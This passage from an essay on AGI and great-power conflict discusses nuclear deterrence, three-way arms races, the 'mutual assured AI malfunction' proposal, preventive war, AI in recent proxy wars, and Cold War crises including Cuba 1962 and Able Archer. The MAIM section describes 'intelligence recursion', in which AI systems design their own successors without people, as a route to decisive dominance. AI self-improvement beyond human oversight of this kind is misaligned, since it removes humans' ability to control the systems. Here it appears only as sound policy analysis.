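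James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the fullest argument that AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence. A successful first strike requires thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work together on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. An AI system could run simulations, but these would rest on guesses about the things the attacker most needs to know, so Fearon does not see how any system could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success.

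The defender can also respond by building cheap decoys, moving its launchers at random and sending submarines to places that are hard to search. Fearon reports a suggestion to base missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Cutting nuclear control systems off from outside networks would make them harder to hack, and an attacker who did disable them would probably have only a short time to destroy the weapons themselves. A country facing a very good missile shield could use weapons other than missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

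Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing at the limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The warning is fair, but governments can't plan around it. More practically, they argue that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon accepts this, and also accepts that countries restoring a weakened deterrent might build more weapons or adopt riskier procedures.

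Countermeasures take time, however. A government can buy decoys in months, but developing a new class of submarine takes a decade or more. Fearon is probably right about two countries that have had time to adjust. He offers less reassurance to a country whose submarines became detectable this year, beyond the point that an attacker would have to be sure it could find nearly all of them.

### Three arsenals instead of two

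If the AI groupings harden into blocs, they will do so when several powers already have nuclear arsenals. In 1947, when countries were choosing sides, only the United States had the bomb. Now the United States, Russia and China can all retaliate against a nuclear attack, and allies such as Japan and South Korea already rely on American nuclear protection.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gave these estimates for January 2025, leaving out retired warheads:

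| Country | Warheads available to the armed forces | Of these, deployed on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 1,718 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 24 |

China's total has probably risen since, because SIPRI found it had been growing by about 100 warheads a year. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030.

In the first Cold War, the two superpowers could settle for equality. Three powers cannot if each wants to match the other two combined. Call their arsenals a, b and c. The first two countries would be satisfied only if:

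a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c

Adding the two inequalities gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, which is possible only if c is zero. Washington faces a version of this problem because it worries about fighting Russia and China at once. SIPRI reported that China had finished or nearly finished about 350 new missile silos. Aiming two warheads at each would take 700, about 40 percent of those the United States has deployed, and American planners would want to replace them to keep up with Russia.

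A country does not have to match its rivals to be able to retaliate, though. China had no more than a few hundred warheads for decades, and Fearon points out that North Korea, with a tiny economy, is now fairly safe from invasion. The three-sided race comes from governments wanting to destroy their rivals' weapons or limit the damage from them, so governments that settled for being able to retaliate could avoid much of it.

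Even allies without nuclear weapons can upset this balance. In *When competition becomes contagious* (2025), Seitz and Ji describe how accurate conventional missiles and better missile defences, built for one rivalry, can threaten a third country's arsenal. In their example, a South Korean system meant to counter North Korea may also worry China, which may then build more weapons against the United States. If AI improved the targeting of conventional missiles, more countries could upset the balance in this way.

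Nuclear weapons will not settle every dispute between the blocs. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. The United States and China can probably protect their own territory by being willing to accept that risk, but it is much less clear which of them would accept more risk over Taiwan.

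### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that AI might produce its own form of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a country that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a country that lost control of one would endanger them. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and governments that expected this would not try to get superintelligence alone. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that they expect this deterrence to become the norm once countries understand the stakes.

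In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise the danger sign of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without people doing any of the research. A small lead could then grow very quickly. They think the threat of sabotage will exist anyway and want to make it more orderly. Governments would discuss which activities they would not tolerate, begin with mild responses and gradually let each other verify activity in their data centres.

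In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. He assumes that the United States leads and China feels threatened.

| Claim | Odds | Main reason to believe it | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence | 70% | AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one | Even a superintelligence might not overcome China's nuclear weapons |
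| China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | Nothing could hold Washington to a promise of restraint once it was dominant | China would fear escalation and might expect to catch up anyway |
| The United States would back down | 60% | Most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than achieve dominance | It might think China was bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

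Multiplying the odds gives the chance that the whole argument holds:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The answer is sensitive to small changes in the three estimates. If each were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent. Delaney's breakdown is still useful because it shows that someone can accept that superintelligence would be decisive while doubting that anyone would act in time.

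### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A country's threat to stop a rival's AI project works only if the country can observe the project. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than the three authors admit. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary model for one and attack without reason. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects anyway, and that countries that fear sabotage will have a reason to accept inspections.

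That is a good reply to the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it is weaker evidence that MAIM would contain it. Americans feared a missile gap for years before satellite images corrected the error, and Washington responded only by building more missiles. Under MAIM, a similar error could lead to an attack.

Critics also ask what would trigger sabotage. AI research is being automated gradually, and Delaney points out that the leader could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would take months or years under most forecasts, and that deterrence has never needed precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and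 no rival has tried to find that limit.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because a cyberattack that blacks out a country is obviously hostile, while AI companies run experiments every day. A government might see those experiments as normal business and be surprised when its rival did not.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a problem with the threat itself. If a country gives up its project, it has lost the project, and if a rival sabotages the project, it has also lost the project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 100 and sabotage works four times out of five. Racing is then worth:

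0.2 × 100 = 20

Giving up is worth nothing to the country, so it races unless racing would make it lose more than 20 in some other way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would, because the country would have to pay for protection, and its refusal to negotiate would show its rivals that it was dangerous and justify stronger measures. The extra loss that deters the country is therefore largely the risk of a wider conflict.

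This makes MAIM very different from MAD. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first. MAIM relies on both sides being ready to attack first, and he fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ but say critics should not judge a system of preemption by the standards of retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

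But Iran had no nuclear weapons. Governments have several times attacked the nuclear programmes of countries that could not retaliate in kind. Israel, for example, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret programme. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, and Soviet diplomats asked in 1969 how Washington would react if Moscow did so, but neither country attacked, although China had only a small arsenal in 1969. A government that wanted to stop an American or Chinese AI project today would face a much more dangerous opponent. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, but a victim that does not know who attacked it may not understand what it is supposed to stop doing.

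### Would leaders believe it?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash of RAND study when a country might be tempted to go to war over AGI, either to secure its benefits or to deny them to a rival. The risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, one he faces himself as a co-founder of Anthropic. Explaining how much AI could change the world may make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed is hardly responsible.

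In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders expect AGI to do matters more for war and peace than what it will really do. He also doubts that China would want to attack. Chinese leaders might prefer to let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, then steal or copy the results and apply them better. An attack would stop the research they hoped to use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

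Rendall and colleagues give two further reasons for restraint. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear-armed country will hesitate to start a war over research that looks harmless. Yet in 1962 Kennedy accepted a serious risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba that did not yet threaten to disarm the United States. A government that could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion might accept a similar risk.

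CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. By the logic of preventive war, the country that is behind is most tempted to attack in the second phase, because that may be its last chance to act. In the third, the leader has a reason to attack to protect its monopoly. Atomic weapons went through similar phases. Stalin learned from his spies that the Americans were building a bomb, but he was fighting Germany and needed American help. The American monopoly later ended without a preventive attack.

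CNAS warns that the phases may blur together, because AGI may not appear at a clear moment or in a form outsiders can see. This uncertainty could help, since a leader who cannot tell when the last chance to act has come may never take it. It could also lead a nervous government to act far too early.

RAND's Rideout strategy is meant to make an attack less attractive whatever leaders believe. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw inspiration from the steps that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and to develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive falling behind for a while would have less reason to panic, and a rival would gain less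 by attacking it.

Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that few people would trust such promises on their own, but they would matter more if both sides were also hard to disable.

Supporters of MAIM and supporters of Rideout disagree most sharply about protection. Hendrycks and Khoja think a heavily protected data centre may be a sign that its owner is preparing to seize dominance, while Frelinger and Mueller consider resilience the main source of stability. The nuclear precedent partly favours Rideout, because silos and submarines made both sides calmer. But a protected data centre can keep making its owner stronger, whereas a protected missile only preserves the power to retaliate. Protection is also expensive up front, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed.

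### Could a lead be decisive?

In *the free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series, Aschenbrenner claimed that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would let a country impose its will on its rivals with losses it was willing to accept. The American nuclear monopoly is the obvious historical test, since no country has ever had a clearer lead in such a destructive weapon. The monopoly did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe or stop Stalin from blockading Berlin. Spies helped end it after four years.

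AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. At the pace Epoch AI estimated earlier, the effective compute behind a frontier model grows about twelvefold a year. A nine-month lead is then worth:

12^0.75 ≈ 6.4

If automated research tripled the exponent, the same nine months would be worth:

12^2.25 ≈ 270

So a lead of a few months could become enormous in an intelligence explosion. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja are not persuaded by the objection that the United States and China are only months apart, which Delaney and Peter Wildeford raised in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). The calculation assumes, however, that researchers keep finding improvements at three times the old rate. Also, 270 times the effective compute does not make an army 270 times stronger, because a country still has to build factories, make weapons and train people to use them. Mazarr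 expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with great gains in some fields and slow ones in others, such as biology, where experiments take time. CNAS similarly argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance.

Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. But stolen model weights are less useful to a country with too few chips to run them, so a lead based on chips would probably last longer than one based on secret methods.

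On this evidence, a lead in AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer or disarm another. It is more likely to decide a limited conventional war, where neither side's survival is at stake. Fearon gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would help defenders more, because attackers have to move and expose themselves, and an invasion fleet would be very easy to see and hit in the Taiwan Strait. But the United States would also have to cross an ocean to help Taiwan, and its ships and bases in the western Pacific are already within range of Chinese missiles.

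## Wars fought through third countries

The American and Soviet armies in Germany never fired on each other, but much of the rest of the world was at war. In *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018), the historian Paul Chamberlin estimates that 20 million people died in wars between 1945 and 1990, most of them civilians. About 14 million of the 20 million died in an arc of Asia from Lebanon to Korea, according to NDU Press (2019).

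Many of these were proxy wars, in which an outside power works against its rival by giving a local side weapons, money or advisers. *Washington's Dangerous China Consensus* (Heer 2025) attributes all 20 million deaths to proxy wars. That figure is too high for proxy wars alone, because Chamberlin's total covers every international and civil war of the period, as *The Book of the Dead* (McCallum) makes clear. Tolls also depend on what researchers count. *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (Lacina and Gleditsch 2005) separates deaths in battle from all the deaths a war causes, including those from hunger and disease.

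Most of the estimates below come from The Nation's *In the Cold War's Bloodlands*, a review of Chamberlin's book. The Vietnam figure is from the Vietnamese government, and the Angola figure is from the history site BlackPast.

| War | Deaths | What outside powers did |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1946–49 | 2 to 2.5 million | Washington armed the Nationalists; Moscow helped the communists in Manchuria |
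| Korea, 1950–53 | More than 3 million | American and Chinese armies fought each other |
| Vietnam, 1955–75 | About 3 million | American troops fought for the South; Moscow and Beijing armed the North |
| East Pakistan, 1971 | Hundreds of thousands, perhaps a million | Washington and Beijing armed Pakistan; Moscow backed India |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | More than 500,000 | Cuban and South African troops fought; both superpowers sent arms |
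| Iran and Iraq, 1980–88 | 680,000 | Washington supplied both sides; Moscow armed Iraq |

### Why the wars were there

In Europe, two large armies faced each other across a clear border. In Asia, the Japanese empire collapsed in 1945 and the European empires soon followed, leaving plenty of weapons and no agreement on who should govern. The same happened later in Africa's colonies. Factions that wanted power needed guns and money, and both superpowers wanted allies.

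Local leaders did much to draw the superpowers into their conflicts. *The Global Cold War*, Young's review of Westad's 2006 book of the same name, describes how leaders who quarrelled with Washington tended to turn to Moscow. They rarely became obedient. Cuba and North Vietnam took Soviet aid but embarrassed Soviet leaders by going further against the Americans than Moscow wanted.

The superpowers also worried about their reputations. American officials feared that if they let a minor ally fall, major allies would stop trusting American promises. This fear could make a country with no oil, bases or trade seem worth fighting a war over.

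The Cold War rivalry didn't turn every local war into a proxy war. Young points out that Truman did not rescue the Chinese Nationalists and that Kennedy resisted pressure to intervene in Laos. In Nigeria's civil war of 1967–70, the Soviet Union and Britain armed the same side.

### Korea

The Korean War began on the initiative of Kim Il Sung, the North's communist leader. He started asking Stalin for permission to invade the South soon after the two Korean states were founded in 1948. Stalin refused until April 1950, mainly because he feared American intervention, and then made Kim get Mao's approval too. Kim attacked on 25 June.

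Truman sent American forces within days, under a United Nations mandate. Stalin had already pulled Soviet advisers back from the front, apparently so that they couldn't be captured and expose Moscow's involvement, according to documents from the Wilson Center. By October the North Korean army was collapsing and American troops were heading for the Chinese border. The Los Angeles Times' *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say* reports that when Kim begged for soldiers, Stalin told him to "Ask China." Mao sent hundreds of thousands of men. The war ended in 1953 with the front line close to where it had started.

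Historians still disagree about whether Stalin expected the United States to intervene in Korea. In August 1950 he told the Czechoslovak president in a telegram that it was useful to have the Americans tied down in Asia. In Kim and Stueck's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Donggil Kim takes this as evidence that Stalin wanted them to intervene. But Stalin wrote the telegram two months into the war, when he had good reason to present a miscalculation as a plan.

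The Korean War is relevant today because it was the only local war of the Cold War that led the United States and China to fight each other. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, which may have made both governments bolder.

### Angola

Angola's war grew out of the end of Portuguese rule. After officers overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon in April 1974, the new government promised Angola independence on 11 November 1975. Three guerrilla movements wanted to govern the country: the broadly Marxist MPLA and the anti-communist FNLA and UNITA. By the spring of 1975 they were at war with each other.

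In July the United States and South Africa began to arm the MPLA's two rivals. Senior American officials advised against it because they thought an MPLA victory would not threaten American interests. The historian Piero Gleijeses argues in Africa Is Country's *Henry Kissinger's Angola* (2023) that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger overruled them because South Vietnam had just fallen and he wanted an easy success to restore American prestige. ADST's *The Search for Peace in Southern Africa* (2014), from an archive of interviews with American diplomats, adds that Washington feared for Angola's oil.

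The MPLA was winning, so South Africa invaded Angola on 14 October. On 4 November Fidel Castro decided to send Cuban troops, who stopped the South Africans short of the capital. Castro had not told Moscow, although American officials called the Cubans Soviet proxies. The National Security Archive's *Secret Cuban Documents on History of Africa Involvement* (2002) reports that Soviet leaders gave no help with the deployment for two months and then offered ten flights. Gleijeses plainly admires the Cubans, but the CIA also concluded that Castro had made the decision himself.

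By the mid-1980s, both superpowers were more committed in Angola's war. The Soviet Union gave the MPLA government $4.8 billion in military aid from 1982 to 1986, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Angola (1975-present)*, and the United States secretly armed UNITA from 1985. Foreign patrons made the war much worse, but it did not depend on them. Angolans went on fighting until 2002, although the Cubans left and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

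### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that nuclear weapons might make small wars more likely. If two rivals are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can risk a smaller conflict without much fear that it will grow. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small war would gain a country 10 and cost it 4, and that a nuclear war would cost it 10,000. If the small war has a one in 1,000 chance of turning nuclear, the expected cost is:

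4 + 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 14

The country stays out. If deterrence cuts the chance to one in 10,000, the expected cost falls to 5 and the war looks worthwhile.

The paradox cannot explain the early Cold War, when millions died in China and Korea before the Soviet Union could reliably retaliate against a nuclear attack. Statistical support for it is also weak. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly more or less likely than other pairs to have low-level conflicts. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* calls the evidence for the theory "very flimsy". But these studies look at conflicts between nuclear powers, so they provide little evidence on whether those powers are more willing to arm a side in someone else's war.

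Ukraine is the best recent evidence for the stability-instability paradox. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, argues that Russia's nuclear threats have kept NATO from intervening directly, which let Russia fight a conventional war against its neighbour. Fear of nuclear escalation has also restrained Russia, which has not openly attacked the NATO countries that supply Ukraine.

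For the United States and China, the paradox may point towards a direct war instead of a proxy war. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The Geography of a U.S.-China War*, argue that leaders could hope to confine a fight over Taiwan to the island and the sea around it. Leaders could not have hoped for that in crowded Central Europe during the first Cold War.

### Who would be the proxies now?

The great wave of decolonisation is over, and few rebel movements can now get weapons by declaring themselves Marxist, but wars are still common. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

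China is much less active in proxy wars than the Soviet Union was. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and its only acknowledged overseas military base is in Djibouti. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, China condemned the attack but sent no forces. China also prefers to do business with everyone in a region, and it would lose some of that business if it openly armed one side.

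However, this restraint is a policy that Beijing could change. Under Mao and Deng, China supplied rebels in Angola, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the fighters who resisted the Soviet army in Afghanistan. China now has far more money and better weapons to offer.

Middle powers have taken over much of the role the superpowers once played in proxy wars. Kempkey and colleagues count at least six foreign states that give material support in Sudan's civil war. One American estimate put the war's dead at up to 150,000 by 2024. UN experts found credible evidence that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was arming one side, which it denies. Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly passed them on. Chinese weapons sales may therefore be supplying the war without China having any plan for Sudan.

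### AI in three recent wars

The war in Ukraine looks most like a Cold War proxy war, especially the one in Afghanistan in the 1980s, when one nuclear power invaded and its rival armed the resistance. American companies have been unusually open about their role in Ukraine. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has supplied software that helps Ukrainian forces choose targets, and Clearview AI gave Ukraine its facial-recognition system. In 2025 the Pentagon paid Auterion, an American-German company, for 33,000 kits that let drones steer themselves to a target. Washington also showed how much control a supplier has when it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025.

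Ukraine also builds its own AI. Its Avengers system scans drone video and picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian official cited by Kempkey and colleagues.

Investigators who took apart Russian Lancet attack drones found small Nvidia computers that help the drones recognise targets. Nvidia is an American company and Washington supports Ukraine, so a chip's origin does not show who meant to supply it. China provides an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, but many of these parts are ordinary commercial goods, and Beijing denies supplying weapons to either side. In 2023 the United States sanctioned the Chinese company Spacety, accusing it of selling radar images of Ukraine to Russian mercenaries. In October 2025 a Ukrainian intelligence official alleged that China was giving Russia satellite data for missile strikes, which both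 governments have denied.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. India struck first, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Both countries used drones on a large scale. Pakistan flew Chinese J-10C fighters armed with Chinese missiles, and American officials told Reuters that the J-10Cs had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. India relied mainly on French, Russian, Israeli and Indian weapons. The United States acted more as a mediator than as a patron.

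There is little public evidence that Chinese AI affected the fighting between India and Pakistan. A deputy chief of the Indian army said that Beijing had given Pakistan live information on Indian positions, which Pakistan denied. A US congressional commission, citing French intelligence, accused China of using fake accounts and AI-made pictures of wreckage to discredit India's French fighters and promote its own.

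India and Pakistan already had opposing great-power patrons in 1971, when the Soviet Union backed India and the United States and China backed Pakistan, although Kempkey and colleagues write that this is happening now for the first time. Washington has since moved closer to India, but it did little to help India in May 2025.

Israel developed its own AI systems to suggest targets in Gaza, and American companies provided some of the computing. Microsoft confirmed in May 2025 that it had sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli defence ministry. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Four months later it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

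China's role in the region is harder to establish. In April 2025 the State Department accused Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, of giving the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, images that helped them attack American warships. The company denied it. Even if the accusation is correct, it does not show that Beijing ordered the company to do so.

Washington and Moscow eventually each backed a side in Angola and tried to make it win, but Washington and Beijing did not do this in any of these three wars.

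### How small wars speed up military AI

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey et al., August 2026) argues that research on AI and war focuses too much on direct conflict between great powers. Smaller wars could make such a conflict more likely by speeding up the development of military AI. Engineers improve weapons as they are used in combat, which in Ukraine has cut development times from years to months. Governments then share the lessons with their partners, and rivals who see a new weapon succeed start funding their own.

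Kempkey and colleagues consider the early steps in this argument close to certain. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange lessons from the war in Ukraine. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory, and Iran has improved drone designs that it later gives to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Armies elsewhere have shifted spending to autonomous weapons and defences against them.

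They are much less sure that any of this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones in Ukraine have made large armoured attacks ruinously expensive, and weapons that favour the defender should make war less tempting. Some of the new military spending would probably have happened anyway. They also accept Scharre's point that military AI may not be an arms race in the usual sense. They conclude that the added danger is plausible but possibly modest.

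A small war could also draw in the great powers directly. Kempkey and colleagues estimate this risk by multiplying four things: how often small wars happen, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often that produces a dangerous confrontation, and how often nobody calms it down. If diplomats now calm 98 out of 100 confrontations and AI reduces that to 96, the last figure doubles, and so does the risk of a great-power war.

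AI could make a proxy war more likely to escalate into a great-power war by leaving leaders less time to decide, or by flooding them with convincing fakes. An autonomous weapon might also attack a patron's forces by mistake. Better warning systems would reduce the risk. On balance, Kempkey and colleagues think it somewhat likely that AI will increase this risk, but the increase may be small.

The obvious objection is that dozens of Cold War proxy wars produced no war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was real but people managed it, sometimes only just. Simple arithmetic supports them. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 3 percent chance of starting a superpower war, the chance of getting through all of them would still be:

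0.97^40 ≈ 0.30

So the absence of a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union is weak evidence that the risk of one was tiny. American and Chinese soldiers did fight each other in Korea.

### Data centres and guns

One hopeful view, which has some merit, is that the two powers will now compete for third countries with chips, models and data centres instead of guns. A data centre is worth little in a war zone, and a power that sells AI systems abroad wants its customers to be stable and able to pay. China's habit of trading with all sides fits this kind of competition much better than proxy war.

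During the first Cold War, the superpowers competed economically in third countries while also fighting proxy wars. The Soviet Union helped Egypt build the Aswan High Dam and also armed it for its wars with Israel. AI makes economic and military aid even harder to separate, since software that sorts satellite images for farmers can also find tanks. Surveillance systems from Chinese and Western companies can help a government crush a rebellion before it attracts a foreign patron, or make the government so oppressive that more people rebel.

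The competition for AI customers also leaves out many war zones. Companies want to build data centres in countries with cheap energy, money and reliable government, such as the Gulf states. Sudan and Myanmar have little to offer them, so this competition gives nobody much reason to end the wars there.

So far, AI competition adds to proxy war more than it replaces it, although the United States and China are less involved in such wars than the superpowers were in the Cold War. The competition may also make them more tolerant of their partners' wars. In 1971 Richard Nixon kept arming Pakistan while its army massacred civilians, partly because Pakistan was helping him open contact with Beijing. Washington now depends on the UAE as a member of Pax Silica and the site of a huge data-centre project involving OpenAI. That gives it a similar reason to say little about the war in Sudan.

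## Crises and accidental war

The superpowers fought each other through proxies, but in a crisis their own forces came close to each other. A tired officer or a faulty sensor could then have started a war that neither government wanted. The best-known cases are Cuba in October 1962 and two alarms in the autumn of 1983. Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis between the United States and China, and both governments would probably use AI to work out what was happening there.

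### Cuba, 27 October 1962

Saturday 27 October was the twelfth day of the Cuban crisis. American spy planes had found Soviet missile sites in Cuba, Kennedy had sent the navy to stop further deliveries, and his generals wanted to bomb the sites and then invade.

| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 10 a.m. | Radio Moscow broadcast a second, tougher letter from Khrushchev, who now also wanted American missiles out of Turkey |
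| Late morning | A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson |
| Around midday | Another U-2 strayed over Siberia |
| About 5 p.m. | American destroyers began dropping small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, come to the surface |
| 7:45 p.m. | Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, secretly offered the Soviet ambassador a deal |
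| About 8:50 p.m. | B-59 surfaced |
| 9 a.m. on Sunday | Radio Moscow announced that the missiles would leave Cuba |

Soviet officers in Cuba fired on Anderson's plane against Khrushchev's orders. The plane had flown over nuclear-armed cruise missiles fifteen miles from the American base at Guantánamo. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the officers could not find their commanding general and had no time to ask Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to bomb the launch site if this happened, and most assumed Moscow had ordered the attack, but Kennedy decided to wait. Khrushchev saw that he was losing control of his troops, which Air & Space Forces Magazine considers a key reason he accepted Kennedy's offer.

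The pilot over Siberia had lost his way near the North Pole because the northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the American fighters sent to protect him carried nuclear missiles. Moscow could have mistaken the flight for a final reconnaissance mission before an attack. Kennedy remarked, "There's always some SOB who doesn't get the word," according to the National Security Archive's account of the day.

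The submarine B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about, and its crew had endured extreme heat and broken equipment. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, took the explosions for an attack and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board.

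The National Security Archive calls this part of Orlov's account controversial, and Arkhipov resented the story. He said that B-59 surfaced because its batteries were flat, and that the danger came afterwards, when an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. According to a press report in the archive's collection, he thought the captain might have dived by instinct, and then nobody would have asked whether the plane was firing at the submarine or around it. "That is war," he said. Neither man is an ideal witness, because Arkhipov wanted to protect the navy's reputation and Orlov was remembering events from decades earlier. But in both versions, a confused crew with a nuclear weapon had to guess whether a war had begun.

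### Two alarms in 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing 269 people. US-Soviet relations were already very bad. Just after midnight on 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

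Petrov reported the alarm as false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. Still, a more obedient officer would have sent a false report of war to Yuri Andropov, a sick and suspicious leader.

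Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in early November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised requesting and approving the use of nuclear weapons. Since 1981, the KGB had been telling its officers abroad to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, including lights left on late in government offices. According to American intelligence, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise, and some loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

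Historians disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that Soviet fears had been genuine and that Washington might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles replied in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew it was an exercise and that their archives show no panic. Both could be right, because the bombs on the aircraft suggest that some commanders were taking precautions, while nobody has found evidence that the leaders in Moscow expected an attack that week. The greatest danger was probably that the Americans would answer the Soviet alert with one of their own, which Perroots helped to prevent. Able Archer was therefore much less dangerous than the Cuban crisis, in which there was already shooting.

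### Why nobody fired

In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had time to change his mind. He and most of his advisers favoured an air strike on the first day, but they had almost a week to argue in secret before he announced the blockade. Slow messages, however, made the crisis worse. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took many hours to reach the White House, and a tougher one arrived before Kennedy had answered the first.

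Doubt also helped. Kennedy doubted that he had to retaliate, and Petrov doubted the warning on his screen. Both could check the latest report against what they already knew. Petrov, for example, had an idea of what a real attack ought to look like, which was not built into the satellite system.

The secret talks gave Khrushchev a way out of the crisis. Robert Kennedy promised that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the promise secret. President Kennedy could hardly have offered this in public without angering Turkey and much of Congress.

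The rest was luck, since nobody had planned for Arkhipov to be on that submarine. Kennedy also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, so the plan his generals preferred was much more dangerous than they thought.

### Taiwan's chips

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, when the defeated Nationalist government fled there, and has not ruled out taking it by force. During a crisis in 1958, China shelled Taiwanese-held islands near its coast, and American commanders drew up plans for nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, although Eisenhower wanted to begin any defence with conventional weapons.

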